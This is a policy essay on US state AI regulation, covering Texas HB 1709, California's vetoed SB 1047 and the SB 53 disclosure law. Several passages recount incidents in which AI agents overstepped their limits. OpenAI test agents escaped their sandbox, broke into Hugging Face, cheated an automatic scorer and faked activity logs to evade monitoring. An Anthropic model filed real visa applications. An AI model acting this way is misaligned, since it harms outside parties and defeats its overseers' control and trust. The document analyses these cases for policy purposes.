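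A company using such a system would have had to write an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to explain what the system was for, what data it used, how well it worked, how the company monitored it, and whether it might discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general could have demanded to see it. A company that failed to fix a violation within 30 days of a warning would have faced a fine of $50,000 to $100,000. Developers would have had to give their business customers a written report on the system's known limits, among other duties.

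Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan criticize this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. Because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, it affects who can apply, and the business might have to write an impact assessment just for posting it. They think the same could happen to an employer who used a chatbot to draft the job description.

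The small firm in this example would have had no obligations under the bill, which exempted every small business, as the federal Small Business Administration defines the term. But if a hospital chain with 20,000 employees advertised for a nurse, the site's algorithm may well be the main factor in who sees the advertisement, so a court could find that the algorithm passes all three tests. The hospital could answer that the site uses the algorithm and the hospital does not, and the bill's definitions do not clearly settle the point. The chatbot's draft almost certainly fails the third test, because its wording would rarely count for more than everything else in deciding who gets the job.

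The bill is easier to apply if the hospital also uses software to score applicants. If the score counts for 50% of the decision, the interview for 30% and references for 20%, the hospital must write an assessment. If the hospital lowers the score's weight to 40% and raises the interview's to 45%, it does not have to, although the score could still determine who is hired. The bill also defines "consumer" to exclude people acting "in a commercial or employment context", so a lawyer could argue that it does not protect job applicants, even though it covers employment decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan were wrong about small firms but right that larger ones would have struggled to know what the law required.

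According to Digital Policy Alert, a bill to replace HB 1709, HB 149, appeared in March 2025 and became law in June. HB 1709 would have done nothing about an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Its duties concerned discrimination and a short list of forbidden uses, and it barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties over systems that were isolated from customers and not yet deployed.

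### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover the most powerful models regardless of their use. The early version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so the law would soon cover ordinary companies. A later version covered only models whose training also cost more than $100 million at market prices.

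The second condition, on cost, automatically raises the compute threshold as prices fall. At a hypothetical price of $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so a model trained with slightly more meets both conditions. If the price halves, the same training costs about $50 million and the law no longer applies. The developer would then have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations for the law to apply.

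The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also required a state agency to reset the threshold for the number of operations from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10^26. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, would come under the law if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

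Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled;
- write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had complied;
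- publish the protocol with any secrets removed, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes committed by a model with little human supervision, as well as other harms of similar gravity. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer could not have released it, or used it internally for anything except training and evaluation. The bill would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

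In SB 1047, California legislators named the disasters they wanted to prevent, and left the developer to design the tests and the auditor to check them. A court would have had to interpret the hardest word in the bill, "unreasonable".

SB 1047 would have partly covered tests like the one OpenAI ran in July 2026. If the prototype had met both thresholds, OpenAI would have needed a shutdown plan before training it. But the bill defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test had not come close to causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

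JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the Assembly passed the bill 49–15, that its supporters included Elon Musk, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, warned it would harm innovation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the same objection. Her own AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The bill's main threshold would have covered World Labs only if it spent over two-fifths of that money on training one model. Her concern makes more sense for start-ups that build on other companies' large models, which might become scarcer or more expensive.

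### Governor Newsom's veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted". He rejected this one for three main reasons. Small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model was used in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It was also not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

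Newsom's first two reasons conflict, since the danger of small models would justify covering more models and the harmlessness of many large ones would justify covering fewer. He could reconcile them by regulating uses, because a small model in a power station may be more dangerous than a large one that writes recipes. His second reason also overstates the burden, because the bill required a developer to write one protocol for a model and placed no duties on someone who asked it for a recipe.

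Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, replied that if developers are allowed to build a system unsafely, the state can't control the system or its users by regulating its use later. Wiener complained that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. Newsom could answer in part that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, but none of those he described in his message regulated the training of frontier models.

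### Why training compute became a poor measure of danger

Most supporters of SB 1047 defended its threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models above this threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They accept that laws often rely on proxies, but object that this one was getting worse.

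In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Such a model often does better when it has more computing power and time to think. Two companies could therefore get quite different abilities from identical models, and a measure of training compute would miss the difference. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon built reasoning models of their own.

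Small models can also work in groups, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of them running together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The July break-in is some reason to take their question seriously, because the agents shared their discoveries, and no measure of training computation would reflect that.

Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. When compute thresholds were new, developers used about 99% of a model's training compute for "pretraining", in which it learns to predict text. By 2025, observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20%, and they expected that share to grow. Legislators have to specify whether to count failed training runs and the computation used to write practice material for the model. They also have to specify when training ends if a model keeps learning after its release. How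 to count compute is unclear when a large model designs a better architecture for a small one, because the small model may get much of its ability from computation that went into the large one.

Lawmakers could answer all these questions, but different states might answer them differently, so that the law covered a model in one state but not in another. If companies kept their count just below the limit, regulators might assign their few experts to checking arithmetic instead of safety.

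A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, since ordinary models eventually pass it. SB 1047 sensibly addressed this with a cost condition and a power to reset the threshold. Neither would have helped with o1-mini, because a threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered many harmless models.

Compute still has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas tests of a model's abilities come later. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applied only to models with known dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason not to look for them. They admit that nobody has found a better property of models to use, and both the EU's AI Act and California's later law, SB 53, rely partly on training compute. Although compute is a fair guide to who is building the largest models, it is a poor way to judge which models can safely be left unregulated.

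### A trigger of $1 billion in yearly spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the company instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. The developer's duties could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree somewhat about how strict they should be. Ball had already criticised compute thresholds elsewhere, and he joined the White House's science office after writing the paper.

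One argument for regulating companies is that legislators need less technical knowledge to do it. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and their spending changes more slowly than their models do. A legislator who can't explain reinforcement learning can still find out which companies spend billions on AI and tell when the list needs updating.

The company is also responsible for risks that no model-based rule would cover. A thief might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the security systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled agent that knows little biology and a weak model with dangerous biological knowledge. The July break-in is good evidence for this argument, because its causes included a credential shared by many test runs and a decision by on-call staff to keep going, neither of which was a property of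 a model.

Supporters of regulating companies compare AI developers to banks. A drug maker's actions do not usually make a medicine riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. But a failure in a bank's operations can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the whole firm. AI developers are more like banks because they constantly change their models and safeguards. A law on companies could also avoid having to define a "new model" by requiring reports at regular intervals and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk.

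The trigger has problems too. A company might avoid it by splitting into three firms that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and that there are so few developers that the trick would be obvious. This is persuasive for simple splits, but it is less clear how to count a partner's chips if a developer pays for them with shares, or which engineers' salaries belong to "general-purpose" research. These disputes would be about accounts instead of operations, and auditors have far more practice with accounts.

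Another worry is that regulating the largest companies could entrench them. The direct effect should be to help small rivals, since they would be exempt, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold. A company whose research budget was approaching $1 billion would have some reason to stop growing, but if compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be only 2% of the budget. Regulatory capture is probably the greater danger, since the regulator would deal with only a few companies.

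The most serious problem with a spending threshold is that it would miss dangerous developers that spend little. This would happen if methods spread until a company with a modest budget could build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure than in strict controls on who may possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without other countries' cooperation. They maintain that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

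### The three triggers applied to one developer

Alder is an invented company that spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research. It pays 60 cents for every 10^18 operations. It trains a large model, A, with 3 × 10^26 operations, for $180 million. It then has A write practice problems with solutions, and uses them to train a small reasoning model, B, from scratch. Training B takes 2 × 10^25 operations and costs $12 million. A large Texas bank uses B's score as the main factor in its loan decisions, and Alder's staff run hundreds of copies of B to search for flaws in software.

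| What happens | Use trigger (HB 1709) | Model trigger (SB 1047) | Company trigger ($1 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder trains A | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Alder trains B | Outside until someone plans a covered use | Depends on what counts | Inside |
| The bank scores loans with B | Inside, with duties for both companies | The bank has no duties | Alder is inside, the bank is not |
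| Alder's staff run copies of B | Outside | Depends on what counts | Inside |

The uncertain entries depend on whether the law counts the work of writing the practice problems as part of B's training. Suppose A used 1.6 × 10^26 operations to write them. If that work counts, B's total is 1.8 × 10^26 operations and $108 million, which meets both of SB 1047's thresholds. If it doesn't, B is far below both. SB 1047 did extend some duties to derivatives of a covered model, but only if they were copies of it, and B is not a copy of A.

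The company trigger covers everything Alder does but does not cover the bank, which knows best how it uses the score. A second invented company, Birch, spends $300 million a year and trains a specialised biology model with 3 × 10^25 operations for $18 million. None of the three triggers covers Birch unless someone uses its model for one of the decisions on HB 1709's list. Birch is the kind of developer Newsom had in mind when he warned about small models, but the use-based approach he preferred might not have covered it either.

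After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to advise the state. Their group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no side on any bill. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to start from what they want to achieve. The measures it lists for setting thresholds include the computation a model takes and the model's effect on the public, counted in users. A threshold based on users suits a rule about harm that spreads through a popular product, but it would have missed the prototype behind most of the July attack, because only a few OpenAI employees used that prototype.

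The report treats disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as separate policies, each of which may need its own threshold. A legislature could therefore require audits only of companies like Alder but require both Alder and Birch to report an escaped agent, since a reporting duty requires little work until something goes wrong. The report also says that lawmakers should be able to update a threshold's value and to replace the measure it uses if that measure stops working. SB 1047 let the state agency change the number of operations but not replace operations with another measure.

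### Rules for downstream firms alone

Advocates of use-based rules can make a good case for starting with the bank that uses a model to assess borrowers. People can use the same model to write a birthday card or to refuse someone a mortgage, and only the second use needs much supervision. Regulating uses lets developers experiment freely and makes the firm that knows the setting think about the harm. The argument is convincing for discrimination in lending, because the bank decides what to use the model's score for and how much weight to give it.

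Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a bank can't detect whether a model learned during training to deceive people, and the model may deceive the bank too. Use-based rules can also cost more in total, since they apply to thousands of firms instead of a few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries gain most from a new technology when many people try it in their own ways. Fewer people will do that if senior managers must approve every use.

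*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves, in a mathematical model with two companies, that weak rules on downstream firms can make products less safe. A generalist builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist adapts it for one purpose. Safety is a single number that starts at zero. Each company can raise it, but the specialist cannot lower it. The cost grows with the square of the increase, so the last improvements are the most expensive. Safer products earn more, and the companies share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum safety level and enforces it perfectly. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

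In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and in this example the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The generalist can spend nothing on safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist pays 0.49², about 0.240, and receives 0.245, so it makes a small profit and stays. The generalist receives 0.245 at no cost, up from the 0.1875 it earned before, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

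The loss in this case is tiny, but a weaker minimum can cause a larger one. With these numbers, the generalist stops investing whenever the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5, so safety can fall by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 it invests as before, and a minimum of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety.

Regulating both companies can leave everyone better off. Suppose the generalist must bring the product's safety to 0.5 and the specialist must then raise it to 1. Each spends 0.25 and receives 0.5, for a profit of 0.25, and the product is twice as safe as it would be without regulation. A private promise between the companies would not be enough, as with two rival developers tempted to rush, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the generalist had done its part.

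The result is a warning about a possible mechanism that nobody has yet shown at work in a real AI market. The model assumes that regulators can measure safety as one number and enforce a minimum perfectly, which they cannot. It also assumes that a specialist can repair whatever the generalist neglects, which may be true of offensive answers in a customer-service chatbot but is doubtful for deception learned in training. It leaves out third parties such as Hugging Face. And HB 1709 did not regulate only downstream companies, since it also required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination. The model's objection applies most strongly to a law that regulates banks and hospitals but not the companies that supply their AI models.

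### Koonin's case against limits on development

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, accepts rules on how people use AI within a country. But he argues in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) that no country can enforce limits on building more capable systems beyond its own borders.

Koonin first argues that limits on AI would be hard to verify. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials that inspectors can find and count. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. He thinks AI leaves no such trace. A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, the methods are public, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds.

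He also expects countries to break any agreement that requires large sacrifices. He cites climate treaties, whose signatories have repeatedly missed or revised their targets, and thinks an AI agreement would be even harder to maintain because AI brings military power. Authoritarian states could cheat in secret while democracies complied openly. Governments would also have to ask their citizens to give up better medicines, diagnoses and harvests, and he doubts any government could do that for long. He thinks a rule that slowed only Western developers would let less accountable countries take the lead.

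Koonin is right that an American law cannot stop the rest of the world from building powerful AI. That is a reason to doubt a global limit, but most of the duties in SB 1047 had a more modest purpose. A state can require a developer in its jurisdiction to have a shutdown plan, and can send an auditor to check it, without inspecting anything in China. The July attack began in an American company's own tests, so a domestic rule could have helped to prevent it whatever other countries did.

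He concedes much of this. He wants frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He sees merit in supervision modelled on bank examiners, who can require a company to fix problems before they become public crises. He rejects making safety tests a condition of release, because the risks are too varied and the technology changes too fast.

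His verification argument is also weaker for frontier models than for smaller ones. His example of undetectable training is a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, but the largest models take far more computing power to train. Inspectors could probably find the data centres, though they would need access to learn what was running inside. This objection is weaker if small models keep catching up with larger ones, as o1-mini did. That trend undermined California's compute threshold, and it would also make an international agreement harder to verify.

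Koonin adds that a developer unhappy with domestic supervision could move abroad or publish its model, whereas a bank depends on its charter and on the central bank. But HB 1709 would have applied to companies that did business in Texas or made products its residents used, wherever they were based. A developer that moved would still have to obey such a law to sell to Americans, although the law would do much less to control what the developer did with unreleased models overseas.

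Other writers at the Hoover Institution, which published Koonin's paper, draw different conclusions from the same dangers. Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI as they would on weapons. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and their colleagues doubt that past arms control is a good guide, and propose a coalition of governments and companies to assess threats and build defences. Koonin would support narrow agreements, such as agreements not to use AI to design biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He admits that countries have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, his model for such agreements, but still thinks it better than nothing. A domestic limit that binds only some of the world's developers could also be better than nothing, provided it does not slow them so much that the others take the lead.

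## California's disclosure law and the incident it did not cover

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law, called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

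### Who must do what

The law sets two tiers of developer and places heavier duties on the upper one. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a developer from escaping the heavier duties by splitting itself into smaller firms.

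| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it yearly, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the day of release | The public, with redactions |
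| Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same office or, in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
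| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | At all times | The attorney general, a federal authority or a manager |

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too.

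The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them proves that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But an engineer who maintains a package server and notices something odd may not qualify. Newsom's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An older state law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53.

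### A standard each company writes for itself

A framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages internal use. The legislature left the decisions on all ten to the company. It could take most of the list from frameworks that developers had already published, which the act calls an industry best practice.

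Legislators therefore had to make very few technical judgements. The only technical number in the main duties is 10^26, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Choosing the other figures, such as $500 million in revenue or 15 days to report, took political judgement but no engineering knowledge.

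SB 53 is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. It avoids the flaw they found in the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, because a large developer must carry out its plan as well as write it. But this can penalise a company for making precise promises. A developer that promises outside testing of every model before release breaks the law if it skips the test once. Another that promises outside testing "where appropriate", and never judges it appropriate, has probably complied, although its models have had less scrutiny. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to use the vaguer wording.

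A company can also rewrite its promises. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. The law required the company to publish and explain any material change, but did not forbid it to weaken its promises.

Critics think this leaves too much to the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not itself require developers to reduce catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited". Even the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill described its approach as "very light-touch".

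The best defence of the law is in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and relies on public bodies to check their claims.

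The argument for letting companies design their own safety tests is fairly strong, since nobody could have written a good testing manual into a statute in 2025. SB 53 is weak on checking, because it gives the state no inspectors and requires no outside audit. A company that redacts its framework must keep the full version for five years, but the act does not give the attorney general the right to see it on request, a right SB 1047 would have granted. The state therefore depends heavily on what companies report to it.

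### The four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses. The July break-in meets the law's preliminary conditions. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, the models involved almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the duty to report covers models a company has never released. The state's reporting form must record whether an incident arose from internal use.

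**Theft of or tampering with a model's weights.** This clause applies if someone accesses, changes or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or injury results. The agents took code from Hugging Face, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported the theft of a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. Even if a foreign intelligence service stole OpenAI's best model, this clause would not require a report until someone was injured or killed as a result.

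The whistleblower part of the same act has a wider version, which also counts damage to property. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that lawmakers had weakened the rule on reporting hacks before passing the bill, so the wider version may be left over from an earlier draft.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.** The act defines a catastrophic risk by what the model does and how much harm could follow. The first part is met if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The agents did the last two when they attacked Hugging Face unsupervised and evaded OpenAI's control.

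The break-in does not meet the law's threshold for harm. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue that the clause covers even a small harm that comes from a risk of this size. That reading is strained, because a risk of losing $1 billion has hardly come true if the loss is small.

The clause on loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it. The clause does not cover property damage, so an escaped model that cost businesses $900 million without injuring anyone would fall outside it, and also outside the clause on catastrophic risk.

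**Deception of the developer** is the closest fit, because it does not require anyone to be hurt. The model must use deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The evidence of deception is mixed. METR and Redwood rarely saw agents trying to deceive people, and most of the trickery targeted the automatic scorer. A scorer grades answers, so OpenAI could say it is not a form of monitoring. But the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI's staff relied on those logs to see what the agents were doing, faking them was deception aimed at monitoring.

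The act's exception for tests may not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". That description is too broad. The exception appears only in the clause on deception and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI designed ExploitGym to make models hack. The company could argue that setting possibly unsolvable tasks invites cheating, but a test that invites a behaviour by accident is not designed to produce it.

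The last condition is arguable, and a court would have to decide what "materially" means. Hundreds of agents worked together to break into a company, partly through previously unknown flaws, which is some evidence that a billion-dollar attack has become more likely. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get help with a test and left nearly all customer data alone.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR and Redwood published their findings about two weeks later. Snow's conclusion is clearly right about injuries and probably right about catastrophic harm, but it is debatable about deception. The company makes the first decision on whether to report, so the state may never learn of a debatable case.

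Wiener blames the veto of SB 1047, and told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the incident. This is uncertain, because SB 1047 also set a high bar for reportable incidents. Its audits and shutdown plans might have helped more than its reporting rule. In July Wiener had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law, and that he had worked hard to produce one the governor would sign.

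Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review concerns which models and companies the law covers, not the definition of an incident, which only the legislature can change.

The break-in could still have violated SB 53 in another way. The law requires OpenAI's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and it requires OpenAI to follow that framework. The company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Whether that violated the framework depends on its wording.

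### A definition that would have covered the break-in

A legislator could close the gap with a fifth clause, for example:

> A critical safety incident also includes any event in which a frontier model, during training, testing or internal use,
>
> (a) enters another person's computer system without permission; or
>
> (b) gets past a barrier that its developer put up to contain it, unless the developer was testing whether the model could get past that barrier.

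This definition doesn't require an injury or a finding about what the model intended. Part (a) covers the attack on Hugging Face and, if California's allegations are right, the access to non-public Australian government data. Part (b) covers the agents' first route to the internet in May and their takeover of the package server in June, when OpenAI could still have prevented the July attack.

Other cases are harder. KQED reports that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos got out of a closed system and sent a message because a researcher had asked it to try. It then reached the wider internet on its own. The exception in part (b) would excuse the requested escape, but Anthropic would have to report the move to the wider internet if that crossed a barrier outside the test.

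The definition would probably also miss a case described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anyone may open that website, so the model arguably did not enter it without permission. A clause covering every unauthorised act that affects an outsider would include this case, but it would also include an agent sending one stray email.

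The Office of Emergency Services could also receive too many reports. If four other developers lost control of agents as often as OpenAI, which counted more than 80 cases, the office would receive more than 400, most of them about minor events. The legislature could require a one-page notice when a model crosses a barrier inside the company, and a full report only when it reaches someone else's system.

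Part (b) also has a flaw similar to the problem with precise promises, because a company that puts up fewer barriers has fewer breaches to report. The clause would work properly only alongside a minimum standard for containing models during testing, and SB 53 does not set one.

### The law's first year

The public still knows little about how well companies have complied. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on incidents, but only from 1 January 2027 and without naming companies.

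Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She added that it was "no secret" that none of the companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed it. The law's definition of an incident focused on the worst possible outcomes and left out smaller failures that might have warned of them, though it was reasonable to prepare for dangers that had not yet appeared.

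As of early December 2026, California appears to have taken no public action to enforce SB 53. The attorney general's suit against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Those laws let the state sue over harm far below $1 billion and ask for changes to OpenAI's testing, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. This voluntary standard is much broader than the one in SB 53, but OpenAI can change it. Many of the industry's disclosures have also come weeks or months after the event.

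Three legislators who wrote their states' AI safety laws seem to accept that legislation alone is too slow. In early September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outsiders verifying it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they expected the technology to move faster than government and said the pact should not replace legislation.

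The Carnegie study shows that officials still have to decide how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. *Trust but Verify* argues that early choices will shape California's approach for years. It also concludes that the state needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

The careers of the people who worked on the study illustrate how few experts there are. One of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Two others who worked on it have gone to companies the state regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the writers, who helped lead the expert group behind the report by Bommasani and colleagues, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is at OpenAI.

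### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

According to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, while Anthropic supported it. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major developer to do so.

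The reversal may be only partial. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones, and did not name SB 53. OpenAI still hopes that state laws will become the basis for a national standard.

The company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also proposed requiring them to strengthen security throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the wording.

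The first change describes the attack on Hugging Face accurately, and the second addresses the takeover of the package server. Both create duties to watch and protect, but neither, as quoted, would require a company to tell the state what it finds. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is also narrower than the illustrative clause, because it requires both a breach of security and a threat to confidential information. If an agent deleted a hospital's appointment system without reading any of it, the incident might not count.

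### Newsom's recommendations

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law. He asked them how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable and how to require a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Some of these ideas had been in the bill he vetoed.

The result was an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, and former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman.

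The report's proposals would change the basic design of SB 53. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) explains that the state would set minimum standards, and independent organisations would check whether companies met them during training as well as at release. Companies would no longer write all of their own standards. The state would need much more technical knowledge than the legislature needed in 2025, although it could draw on national and international standards.

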